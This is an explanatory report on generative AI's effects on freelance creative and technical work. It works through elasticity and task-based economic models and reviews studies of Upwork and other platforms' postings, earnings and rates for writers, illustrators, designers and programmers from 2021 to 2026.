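# Generative AI and skilled creative and technical work: who loses work and how fast

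## How a tool can raise output and still cost people work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video, 3D models or computer code from a written instruction. Companies train it on very large collections of existing work, much of it made by people who sell such work for a living. Image generators became publicly available in 2022, and in November of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes prose and code. Machine translation already existed before then, but for most other work of this kind, a client who wanted something made to order had to hire a trained person or go without.

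When output per worker rises, employment and pay can each rise or fall. People often conflate these three measures when arguing about generative AI, so it helps to start by following what happens to a single piece of work.

### One book cover

Before image generators arrive, a small publisher pays a freelance illustrator $600 for a cover painting that takes 20 hours, or $30 an hour.

The illustrator may use an AI tool to try out compositions and fill in backgrounds, and finish in 10 hours instead of 20. This is a productivity gain, meaning more or better output per hour of human work. Who benefits depends on the fee. If it stays at $600, the illustrator earns $60 an hour. If it drops to $300, the illustrator earns $30 an hour, as before, and the publisher saves $300.

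Suppose a publisher's marketing assistant types a description into an image generator and sends one of the results to the printer as a book cover, instead of commissioning an illustrator. This is displacement, the loss of paid work by people because a tool, or a client using a tool, now does it. Such losses are hard to count partly because nobody is dismissed and the illustrator is simply never contacted about the job.

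In another possible case, the illustrator still paints by hand for 20 hours, but the publisher offers $400 because a passable cover now costs almost nothing. The illustrator keeps the commission, but hourly pay falls to $20. This is skill devaluation, a fall in what a trained skill earns because others can produce an acceptable result without it.

In practice, these routes combine. An illustrator who used to finish a cover in 20 hours for $600 and now finishes one in 10 hours for $200 has doubled output per hour but lost a third of hourly pay. A lower fee alone doesn't show devaluation, because a cover at half the old price pays less per hour only if it still takes more than half the old time.

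The same caution applies to reports of time saved. At K&K Design, an animation studio in Nagoya, animators use AI to draw in-between frames, which connect the key drawings. A week of this work now takes a few hours, according to *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a London School of Economics study funded by Netflix. The studio could use the saved time to make more animation or to reduce its staff, and the time saving alone does not show which.

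### The arithmetic of cheaper work

Suppose publishers commission 100 covers a year at 20 hours each, or 2,000 hours of illustration, and a tool cuts the time per cover to 10 hours. If publishers still buy 100 covers, half the work is gone, but if lower prices lead publishers to buy 200, the total returns to 2,000 hours. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. Economists measure this as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

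*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) shows how output per hour affects total hours of work. In a competitive market, the price of a piece equals the hourly wage divided by output per hour. Total hours equal the quantity buyers want divided by output per hour. A one per cent rise in output per hour therefore changes total hours by (e − 1) per cent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Total hours grow if e is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

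For a large change the steps are these. Hours per piece fall by a share s, so each piece takes (1 − s) of the old time. The price falls in step, to (1 − s) of the old price. If the elasticity stays constant at e, buyers increase their purchases by the factor (1 − s)^(−e). Multiply the number of pieces by the hours per piece:

total hours, as a multiple of the old total = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

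With s at 50 per cent, total work falls by about 29 per cent if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises by about 41 per cent if e is 1.5. In covers and hours, starting from 100 covers and 2,000 hours:

| Elasticity | Covers bought | Illustrators' hours | Illustrators' hours if clients make 30% of the covers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 1,414 | 990 |
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
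| 1.5 | 283 | 2,828 | 1,980 |

The last column adds displacement, with clients taking 30 per cent of commissions in-house. Even where demand is elastic enough to create 41 per cent more work, this leaves illustrators with slightly less to do than before (1.41 × 0.7 is just under 1), although publishers have far more covers. Where e is 0.5, illustrators are left with half their old hours.

Halving the time is more than most experiments have found. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the trials up to September 2025 and put the productivity gains from the models of the time at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled settings and 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces. If these gains are in output per hour, a 60 per cent gain cuts the hours per piece by 37.5 per cent. Total work then falls by 21 per cent if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by 26 per cent if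 it is 1.5.

The s in the formula must also cover the whole piece, from briefing to delivery. If drawing in-between frames takes a fifth of the hours spent on an animated film and a tool removes nine tenths of those hours, the whole film takes 18 per cent less time.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in a way that matters to illustrators.

The formula assumes that the entire saving reaches the client as a lower price. If illustrators instead hold the fee at $600, publishers still buy 100 covers, total hours fall to 1,000, and each hour pays $60. The trade's income is unchanged, but there is only enough work for the same people at half their hours or half the people at full hours. With full pass-through, pay per hour stays at $30 because the fee falls in proportion to the hours each cover takes. The formula therefore leaves out skill devaluation, which would make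 the fee fall faster than the hours.

It also assumes that quality stays the same. Bessen points out that new technology can improve quality, customisation or speed of delivery, any of which can raise demand even if the price doesn't change. Demand could also fall if readers come to think less of books with generated covers.

The weakest assumption is probably that elasticity stays constant as prices fall. Bessen traces the reason to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the price of stone in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, people start using it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Each further price cut adds uses that people value less, until stone already serves most of the worthwhile ones. Demand for book covers should behave similarly. A self-published novelist who would never have paid $600 for a cover may well pay $150, but the number of novels that need covers is limited.

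Bessen estimated how much the elasticity of demand fell in three American industries. For steel, it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Demand for cotton cloth also became inelastic, after elastic demand had let jobs multiply through most of the nineteenth century. In all three industries, employment grew while demand was elastic and shrank after it had become inelastic. American steel plants had over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and about 100,000 in 2011, though some of that loss came from foreign trade.

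Assuming a constant elasticity can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the values that clients put on covers follow an exponential distribution, one of the shapes that Bessen considers. The elasticity is then proportional to the price. If it starts at 1.5, halving the price raises work by about 6 per cent, compared with 41 per cent under the constant-elasticity formula. The elasticity is now 0.75, so halving the price again cuts work by 27 per cent, to below its original level. A trade can therefore gain work in its first few years with a tool and lose it over the following decade, even if the tool's effect on each piece stays the same.

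The formula also becomes less plausible when s is large. If a tool removes 90 per cent of the hours, an elasticity of 1.5 implies that clients buy about 32 covers for each one they bought before. Few markets for made-to-order work seem able to grow that much.

Bessen also limits the argument to technology that makes workers more productive. If a machine replaces workers completely, more demand for the product no longer creates work for them. In 2018 Bessen considered complete replacement rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Bessen expected most automation to remain partial, but only for the next 10 or 20 years. A client who uses an image generator instead of hiring an illustrator comes close to complete replacement, because the illustrator does none of the work on that commission.

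### Which tasks the tool takes

So far we have treated the work of making a cover as a single block of time that shrinks. Economists who study automation usually break work into tasks instead and ask which ones a machine takes over.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separate three effects of technology on demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for the tasks that people still do, because cheaper production increases output. The reinstatement effect puts labour back into production when technology creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. In the book trade, such tasks might include checking generated images for errors and borrowed material, or designing moving covers for online shops. The other two effects may outweigh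 the displacement effect, so the term covers more than displacement in the sense of paid work that people have actually lost.

The three effects do not necessarily balance. In American data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In later work, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise, Acemoglu and co-authors warn of "so-so automation", where the machine is only marginally better than the person. The firm saves a little, so prices hardly fall and output hardly grows, but the worker still loses the task. A generated cover that is slightly worse than the painted one but somewhat cheaper would be an example.

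Optimists expect reinstatement, meaning that new kinds of work will replace what is lost. Davies and colleagues point out that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and write that technology has never been associated with large-scale pressure on employment or wages. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, cite the same figure for the United States but are more cautious. They note that new kinds of expertise typically benefit different people from those whose expertise has lost its value, and that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising during the Industrial Revolution. An economy that takes a lifetime to replace its lost jobs can be healthy on average, but an illustrator who loses commissions in 2023 needs new work within a year or two, and it has to be work an illustrator can do.

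*Expertise* (2025) sets out in full Autor and Thompson's own theory, which concerns pay. It begins with American accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks, who checked stock and computed prices. Software took over much of the routine work in both occupations. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

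The explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that a person can do every task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it. The second is that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task can then enter the occupation.

Software automated the easier tasks of accounting clerks and left them with problem-solving, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. It automated the harder tasks of inventory clerks, such as tracking and pricing, and left them with counting and stocking. Far more people could do that work, and pay fell. In general, automating the expert tasks of a job lowers its pay and opens it to more people, and automating the inexpert tasks does the opposite.

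To test this beyond two examples, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary of task descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. They counted a task as expert if its description was full of rare words that belong to a particular field, and as inexpert if it used everyday language. They then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and matched the result to pay and employment in 303 occupations. Where the required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent and employment fell.

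The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which rose in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them. Autor and Thompson conclude that the number of tasks acts like demand for labour, while the level of expertise acts like supply.

In Autor and Thompson's model, the number of accounting clerks falls because fewer people qualify for the work. But clerks may instead have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them, which is the result the elasticity formula gives when e is below 1. Autor and Thompson exclude this possibility by assuming an elasticity above 1, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it remains a plausible alternative. Former clerks end up in much the same position under either explanation, but the difference matters for forecasts because training more people would help only under the first.

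Painting is a cover illustrator's expert task, while preparing print files and answering the publisher's notes are inexpert ones. The theory predicts that a tool that prepares files would make the occupation harder to enter and better paid. An image generator, however, automates the painting itself. If the remaining job consists of choosing and adjusting images, many more people can do it, and the likely outcome is skill devaluation, even if more people make covers.

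A task can be a minor part of one job and the main skill in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but the core skill of an editorial assistant, so a tool that proofreads helps the professor and makes the assistant's skill less valuable. Autor and Thompson apply this to programming, where writing routine code is a minor task for senior engineers but juniors' main marketable skill. They expect juniors' pay to fall, though the number of juniors could rise. So far, however, American payroll studies have found fewer young workers in the most exposed jobs.

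The analysis so far assumes that a job's tasks stay bundled together. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, consider what happens when they can be separated. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone while the worker does the other. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over one and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, so the outcome again depends on elasticity. If the tasks are hard to separate (a strong bundle), AI improves the work, but the worker remains in charge of it and keeps a share of what the client pays.

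Luis Garicano uses travel agents as an example in *The task is not the job*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent. Searching for flights and issuing tickets was easy to separate from the rest of their work, and American travel-agent employment is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com-era peak. Those who stayed sell planning and personal itineraries. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano thinks the remaining agents earn more because they kept the strong part of the job, but some of the rise may have come from the lowest-paid workers leaving, which also raises the average.

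In this account, three things make a bundle of tasks strong. Clients' needs may be hard to predict, so nobody can separate routine cases from delicate ones in advance. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. Responsibility may also be hard to divide if something goes wrong.

Clients have some reasons to hire a human illustrator for a book cover. Authors change their minds, an illustrator who has read the manuscript paints a better picture, and somebody has to answer for it if the image resembles another artist's work. Whether those reasons are enough depends on the client. A large publisher with a legal department may want a person who is accountable, but a novelist selling e-books at $2.99 may not.

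Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling tasks together can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, an art director might stay on but use AI for the small assignments they used to send out.

A tool that helps workers can also come to replace them as it improves. In another essay, Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano describes workers with simple tasks who become steadily more productive with AI until it can do the work alone and their work becomes worth nothing. Productivity figures from the years before that point would look excellent, and nobody could predict the loss from them. Firms and governments can delay that point by choosing not to adopt the tool.

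### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the public discussion relies on exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Most researchers start from O*NET, a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks and their importance. Depending on the study, AI specialists, crowds of workers, programs that compare task descriptions with patents, or language models then rate the tasks. In one much-used version, Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it could do each task at least as well as a person in half the time. An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings, weighted by importance. If an illustrator had four equally important tasks and AI could do two of them, the score would be 50 per cent.

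Such a score is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it does not measure jobs lost, for reasons that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list. The ratings describe how people work today, which a powerful tool may make obsolete. They are not linked to wages, prices, costs or the likelihood that anyone will adopt the technology. They are also opinions, which may become outdated as the systems change. Researchers disagree on whether a high score means that an occupation will shrink or only change.

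Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, also objects that averaging exposure across a job's tasks treats them as separable, as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, adds that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ a great deal if exposure is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across the whole job in the other.

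Past forecasts of automation give reason for caution. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. About a decade later, Silicon Continent reports, the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections showed the occupation growing by 5 per cent up to 2034.

Job postings quickly show what clients want to buy, in fine categories, and the budgets they offer. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares postings on the freelance platform Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the findings. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations but only 1.3 per cent of the postings. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing postings fell more than twice as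 fast as postings overall.

That fits clients writing their own copy, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody matched the two datasets, so they can't show whether a given client cancelled a posting and used ChatGPT instead, and the authors treat the comparison as descriptive. Commissions that clients never post aren't recorded, and a posting doesn't show whether anyone got the job or at what price.

Total postings on the platform fell over those two years, so a category could keep or even increase its share of them and still offer less work.

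Payroll records and government registers show who has a job, how old they are and what they earn, which job postings cannot. They are the best source on employees but a poor one on illustrators or translators, many of whom are freelancers and so don't appear on a payroll. The occupational categories can be coarse, and payrolls record that a job ended but not why. Findings also differ between countries. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast the American findings on junior workers with Danish data, where the effects were smaller than 1 per cent.

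Surveys by unions and professional societies reach people who do not appear in payroll data, and can ask about work that was never offered. But they may overrepresent people who have lost work, since a translator who has lost half of a year's income has more reason to respond than one who is busy. Respondents also may not know why they lost work. They may blame AI when a client ran out of money, or fail to suspect AI when it was the cause.

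People also confuse expected losses with actual ones. Davies and colleagues report that most of the British writers surveyed by the Society of Authors in 2024 expected their earnings to fall. Finding out whether they have already lost income requires a separate question.

None of these sources shows what would have happened to the same workers without the tool. Researchers usually estimate this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

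Suppose illustrators on a freelance platform earned $2,000 a month on average in the year before image generators and $1,500 in the year after. It is tempting to blame the tool for the whole $500. But sound engineers on the same platform, whose work the generators hardly touched, went from $1,800 to $1,600, perhaps because clients had less to spend. If illustrators would have lost the same $200 anyway, they would have earned $1,800 without the tool. They earned $1,500, so the estimated effect is a loss of $300 a month:

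(1,500 − 2,000) − (1,600 − 1,800) = −500 + 200 = −300

The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. No data can confirm this, because nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. Researchers check whether the groups moved together in the years before the tool arrived. This check is useful, but it cannot rule out a second shock that came at the same time as the tool and hit one group harder, such as a slump among the game studios that hire illustrators.

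The estimate also depends on whether "parallel" means losing the same number of dollars or the same percentage. If illustrators would have lost the same percentage as the sound engineers, the estimate is $278.

AI can also affect the comparison group. Chin and colleagues cite research showing that freelancers in exposed fields move away from their old line of work. If some illustrators start bidding for sound work and push earnings there down by $50, the estimate would still be $300 when the true loss from the tool is $350. And if AI lowers both groups' earnings by the same amount, the method misses that part of the effect because it measures only the gap between them.

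## Freelancers after ChatGPT and the image generators

The first solid measurements of work lost to generative AI came from websites where clients hire freelancers by the job. On Upwork, Fiverr or Freelancer.com, a client who needs a logo or an article describes the task, sets a budget and chooses from the bids.

Demand on freelance sites can change within weeks, because a client who decides to use ChatGPT doesn't have to dismiss anyone or wait out a notice period and can simply stop posting jobs. Each posting has a date, a description and often a budget, and freelancers list their hourly rates on public profiles, so researchers can follow both demand and asking prices closely. Ordinary employment changes more slowly. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou attribute this to rigid employment contracts and to the mix of tasks in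 a salaried job, such as email, meetings and dealing with clients, only some of which AI can do. Early use of AI may therefore not show up in employment statistics.

The same features make it risky to apply the results to salaried work. A client who posts a job has already separated one task from the work around it, so the bundle of tasks is about as weak as it can be. A salaried designer who no longer draws web banners still has the rest of the job. Employees may even gain where freelancers lose. If a marketing assistant starts using ChatGPT to write product descriptions that the company used to commission from a freelancer, only the freelancer loses work.

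Many freelancers also earn very little on these sites. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) report in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that the average Upwork freelancer in their data started a job about once every three months and earned $171 a month there. Such data don't include what freelancers earned elsewhere.

### Job postings, 2021 to 2023

For *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu collected 1,386,642 job postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform that they do not name. An algorithm grouped the postings by the skills that clients tend to request together, and they kept eight groups for their main analysis. The comparison groups were data entry, video services and audio services, which they call manual-intensive. They compared these with three groups to measure the effect of ChatGPT (writing, engineering, and software,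 app and web development) and with two to measure the effect of image generators (graphic design and 3D modelling). They left out translation because Google Translate had already affected it. The final sample, limited to fixed-price jobs in the 61 largest countries, had 1.2 million postings from about 542,000 employers.

The estimates come from a difference-in-differences analysis of the logarithm of the number of postings. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings in the three exposed groups fell by 0.234 more on the log scale than postings for manual-intensive work, a relative fall of 21 per cent (e^(−0.234) − 1). Postings for image work fell by 17 per cent relative to the same comparison group in the year after July 2022, when the first of the new image generators opened to the public.

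Demirci and colleagues ran each estimate in four ways, which differ in how they handle zeros and in how they construct the comparison. Converted to percentages, the results are:

| Type of work | Relative fall in postings, main method | Range across the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30% | 21–32% |
| Software, app and web development | 21% | 15–21% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8–21% |
| Graphic design | 18% | 12–18% |
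| 3D modelling | 16% | 3–16% |

The drop in postings for writing work is well supported. It was large with every method used, and postings fell most in the kinds of work that people most often searched for together with "ChatGPT" on Google.

The result for 3D modelling is much less certain. One of the four methods, which allows the effect to vary between groups and over time, gives a fall of 3 per cent that could easily be chance. It is also unclear why image generators would have reduced 3D work, since those of 2022 made flat pictures. Perhaps some clients had wanted 3D models only to get pictures of them. ChatGPT, which came out four months into the period, may also have caused part of the fall. If the period ends before ChatGPT's release, the main method gives a fall of 10 per cent for 3D modelling and 15 per cent for graphic design.

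The main method's weighting is another reason to doubt the image results. It gives every combination of country, week and type of work the same weight, so audio services in a small country count for as much as data entry in the United States. In plain totals, graphic design rose from 22.2 to 24.3 per cent of all postings after the image generators arrived, and 3D modelling from 5.5 to 6.0 per cent. The three comparison groups together rose from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent, so graphic design and 3D modelling fell by only 1 or 2 per cent relative to them. The same calculation for writing after ChatGPT gives a fall of 28 to 29 per cent, close to the published estimate.

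This sum is crude because a few large countries dominate the totals, but it shows how much the estimated loss depends on the comparison group. Most of that group's gain came from video services, whose share of postings rose by more than a quarter. If demand for online video was booming anyway, video editors are a poor guide to what would have happened to graphic designers without AI, and the published figures overstate the loss. Data entry could bias the estimates the other way, since AI may have taken some of that work too.

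The published abstract of *Who Is AI Replacing?* adds that the remaining jobs in the exposed groups were more complex and offered higher pay. The evidence in the 2024 draft comes from employers who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release. Compared with manual-intensive work, their maximum budgets rose by 5.7 per cent, the number of skills listed per job by 0.5 per cent, and the number of bids per job by 8.6 per cent.

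Average budgets can rise without anyone's rate going up. Suppose a client used to post one $50 blog article and one $500 white paper every month, and now writes the blog articles with ChatGPT. The client's average budget rises from $275 to $500, even though the budget for a white paper hasn't changed and the client spends less overall. A budget is also only an offer, and as few as a quarter of postings on this platform led to a hire.

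### The same months from the freelancer's side

Hui and colleagues followed about 92,500 Upwork freelancers month by month from January 2022 to April 2023, which shows changes for individuals that a count of postings can't. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT came out, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent relative to the second's, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent.

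The three economists repeated the analysis for freelancers in design, image editing and art, starting from April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. These freelancers' jobs and earnings also fell. In their later account for Brookings, the economists describe the effect as identical in size to that of the text tools.

The 2 per cent fall that Hui and colleagues found is far smaller than the 30 per cent that Demirci and colleagues found for writing. Much of the gap comes from how Hui and colleagues measured jobs.

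More than four in five freelancers in their sample start no job in a given month, and zero has no logarithm. So they used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero. For small numbers, a fall of 0.02 on this scale is not a fall of 2 per cent. The separate figures that Hui and colleagues give for finding work at all and for jobs per working freelancer are easier to interpret. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about a tenth of its earlier level. Those who did find work took on 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together these imply

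0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86

or about 14 per cent fewer jobs. This is only a rough figure, but it is far from 2 per cent, the number that newspapers usually repeat.

The rest of the gap has several plausible causes. Hui and colleagues' data end in April 2023, three months before those of Demirci and colleagues, while the losses were still growing. Their comparison group probably includes programmers, who may also have lost some work to ChatGPT. Their sample includes only profiles still active in April 2023, so it omits freelancers who had closed their accounts and who probably did worse than average. Since most postings never lead to a hire, clients can also post far fewer jobs without hiring many fewer freelancers.

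Hui and colleagues also tested whether better freelancers were safer, using six measures of quality: past jobs, past income, the skill level of past jobs, client success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "top rated" badge. On all six, better freelancers appeared to lose more after ChatGPT, though for earnings only the badge made a clear difference. The result was stronger for the image tools. Designers and artists with above-median past earnings lost a further 7 per cent of jobs and 14 per cent of earnings, on the same imperfect scale.

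*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, states without qualification that top performers are hit hardest. The working paper calls the evidence for this suggestive, which seems right, at least for writers. The safer conclusion is that a good record gave no protection.

### Substitutes, complements and beginners

AI doesn't threaten all writing work equally: website filler and novels, for example, face different risks. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, therefore divided more than 3 million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 narrow clusters of skills. They sorted the clusters using the language model GPT-4o, then checked its labels themselves. A cluster was substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well without an expert's help. It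 was complementary if the work still needed an expert, but the model could cut the expert's time by at least half. They classified 12 clusters, mostly in writing and translation, as substitutable, 59 as complementary and the remaining 45 as unaffected.

After ChatGPT's release, postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 24 per cent relative to the unaffected ones. Most of that gap came from a 17 per cent rise in postings in the unaffected clusters. Postings in the substitutable clusters themselves fell by about 11 per cent (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues put this fall at 7 per cent because they subtract 17 from 24 instead of multiplying the changes.

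Postings for "about us" pages fell by 59 per cent and for property descriptions by 52 per cent, again relative to the unaffected clusters. Blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell by 20 per cent, while fiction writing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant fall. Complementary work as a whole barely changed, but postings for AI chatbots nearly tripled. Teutloff and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from any single cluster, because some were already following a different trend before ChatGPT.

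The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting three weeks or less, which made up about half of all postings. The declines in longer substitutable jobs were smaller and not statistically significant.

Clients on this platform also state whether they want a cheap novice, an intermediate or a veteran. In the substitutable clusters, postings fell relative to unaffected work by 17 per cent for novices, 24 per cent for intermediates and 26 per cent for veterans. The differences between levels are within the margin of error, but they fit with Hui and colleagues' finding that experience did not protect writers.

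In complementary work, such as much of programming, demand weakened only for novices. Postings for them fell by about 15 per cent relative to novice postings in unaffected clusters. But novice postings in those clusters had risen by about a third, so complementary postings for novices still grew by roughly 14 per cent. This slower growth is milder than the contraction that Teutloff and colleagues describe. They attribute the weaker demand to companies giving AI tools to their junior staff and then needing less help from junior freelancers.

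Competition for the remaining work increased. Applicants per posting in the substitutable clusters rose by about 22 per cent relative to unaffected work, mainly because there were fewer postings. Average budgets did not change significantly. The estimate was a fall of 12 per cent, with a wide margin of error, so it does not suggest that the remaining work was better paid.

### Where the freelancers went

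Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used complete records of postings and bids on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the most exposed kinds of work, the number of bids fell, but the number of jobs fell further, so each job attracted more bidders.

Freelancers also moved into programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 for other work. ChatGPT made the move possible by writing code for people who could not have written it alone. Freelancers with better ratings and higher earnings per bid moved most, and those who moved benefited. But demand for programming was falling too, so the newcomers made competition worse for the programmers already there.

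A study by Shun Yiu, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans covers 312,143 freelancers on a leading platform. Freelancers who had been active for at least three months before ChatGPT was released submitted 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids afterwards, while total contracts and earnings on the platform stayed steady. Some of that fall is probably ordinary turnover, because some members of any group chosen for being active at one date will later stop. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, described an early version of the study.

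Copywriters and translators, whose markets had shrunk, were far more likely than other freelancers to try new categories of work. Demand held up better in software and data analysis, but many more freelancers entered those fields, especially from abroad. Established freelancers there, particularly the more skilled ones, made a smaller share of their bids on contracts worth over $1,000.

Chin and colleagues describe the 2026 version of the same study differently, reporting that exposed freelancers direct their bids towards higher-value contracts. The result may have changed between versions, or the two summaries may refer to different groups of freelancers. In both summaries, exposed freelancers leave their old field, but it is unsettled whether they end up bidding for better or worse work.

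### Upwork and Fiverr since 2025

These studies of demand all stop in 2023, when the tools were far weaker than they are now. The most recent figures come from a November 2026 report by Chin and colleagues, employees of OpenAI and Upwork. It gives each category's share of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026 and the change from a year earlier.

For each category, the last column of this table gives the change in total postings that would keep its number of postings the same, because shares alone can't show whether a category grew.

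| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Change in total postings that would keep the number level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | +45% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | +13% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | +1% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.30% | 1.34% | −3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | −14% |

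Content writing's share of job posts on the site fell by almost a third in one year, three years after ChatGPT's release. Unless total posts grew by at least 45 per cent, clients posted fewer writing jobs than the year before. Illustration jobs almost certainly fell too. Video and animation jobs probably grew, and it is unclear whether 3D modelling jobs rose or fell.

The report doesn't include Upwork's totals for the jobs its clients post. *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, cites an independent analysis of 2.2 million Upwork postings but doesn't say who conducted it. The analysis found that total postings fell by about 9 per cent in 2025. Writing postings fell by 32 per cent and translation postings by 20 per cent, while design and creative postings grew by 0.5 per cent.

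Nobody has published the change in total postings between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If the total also fell by 9 per cent over that period, postings would have fallen by about 37 per cent for content writing, 19 per cent for illustration and 6 per cent for 3D modelling, and risen by about 6 per cent for video and animation. These figures suggest that an almost flat figure for "design and creative" could hide growth in video and a decline in illustration.

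None of this proves that AI caused the changes. Chin and colleagues checked whether the categories overrepresented in ChatGPT use, relative to their share of Upwork, lost share there between early 2023 and late 2025. The results matched what substitution would predict in 43 of 63 categories. Chance alone would produce about 32 matches, so there is a loose pattern.

The column in The Financial Express also reports that Fiverr's active buyers fell from a peak of 4.3 million in late 2022 to 3.6 million at the end of 2024 and 3.1 million in December 2025, which would be a 28 per cent drop in three years. It cites no company filing for the figures.

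The number of buyers began to fall at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests a link, but there is no comparison group, and buyers can leave a freelance site for many other reasons. Revenue held up because the remaining buyers spent more, $342 each by the end of 2025. The columnist concludes that AI took the cheapest work and left the complex commissions. That may be right, but average spending per buyer rises whenever small customers leave, for any reason.

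### What clients will pay for

So far the evidence is mostly about the quantity of work. Prices are harder to study because researchers usually see what a client offers or a freelancer asks, rather than what the client pays, and because the jobs keep changing.

Upwork often points to the higher pay of freelancers who work with AI. They earn over 40 per cent more per hour than those doing other work, according to Upwork data reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Kelly Monahan, who runs Upwork's research institute, told Axios that the extra money typically goes to people who already had experience in their field.

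Chin and colleagues' figures make that premium look less impressive. Hourly rates in postings that involve AI are 9 per cent higher than in others, but only 1.5 per cent higher when they compare postings in the same category and month. Fixed-price budgets are 52 per cent higher on the same basis, but the jobs are also bigger. On hourly contracts that involve AI, freelancers work about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Freelancers who win AI projects therefore get more hours of work at almost the same hourly rate.

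*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that skills have lost value on a freelance platform. Siddiq and Zhang studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022, and the 2.26 million contracts they won between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter from their posted hourly rate and profile information such as education, past jobs, portfolio and client reviews. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in fields more and less exposed to AI.

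In the most exposed fields, the importance of all signals of skill or reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent relative to a field with no exposure. The importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage in winning contracts, and clients shifted towards cheaper ones. The effects were largest towards the end of the period, which suggests the market has not yet settled.

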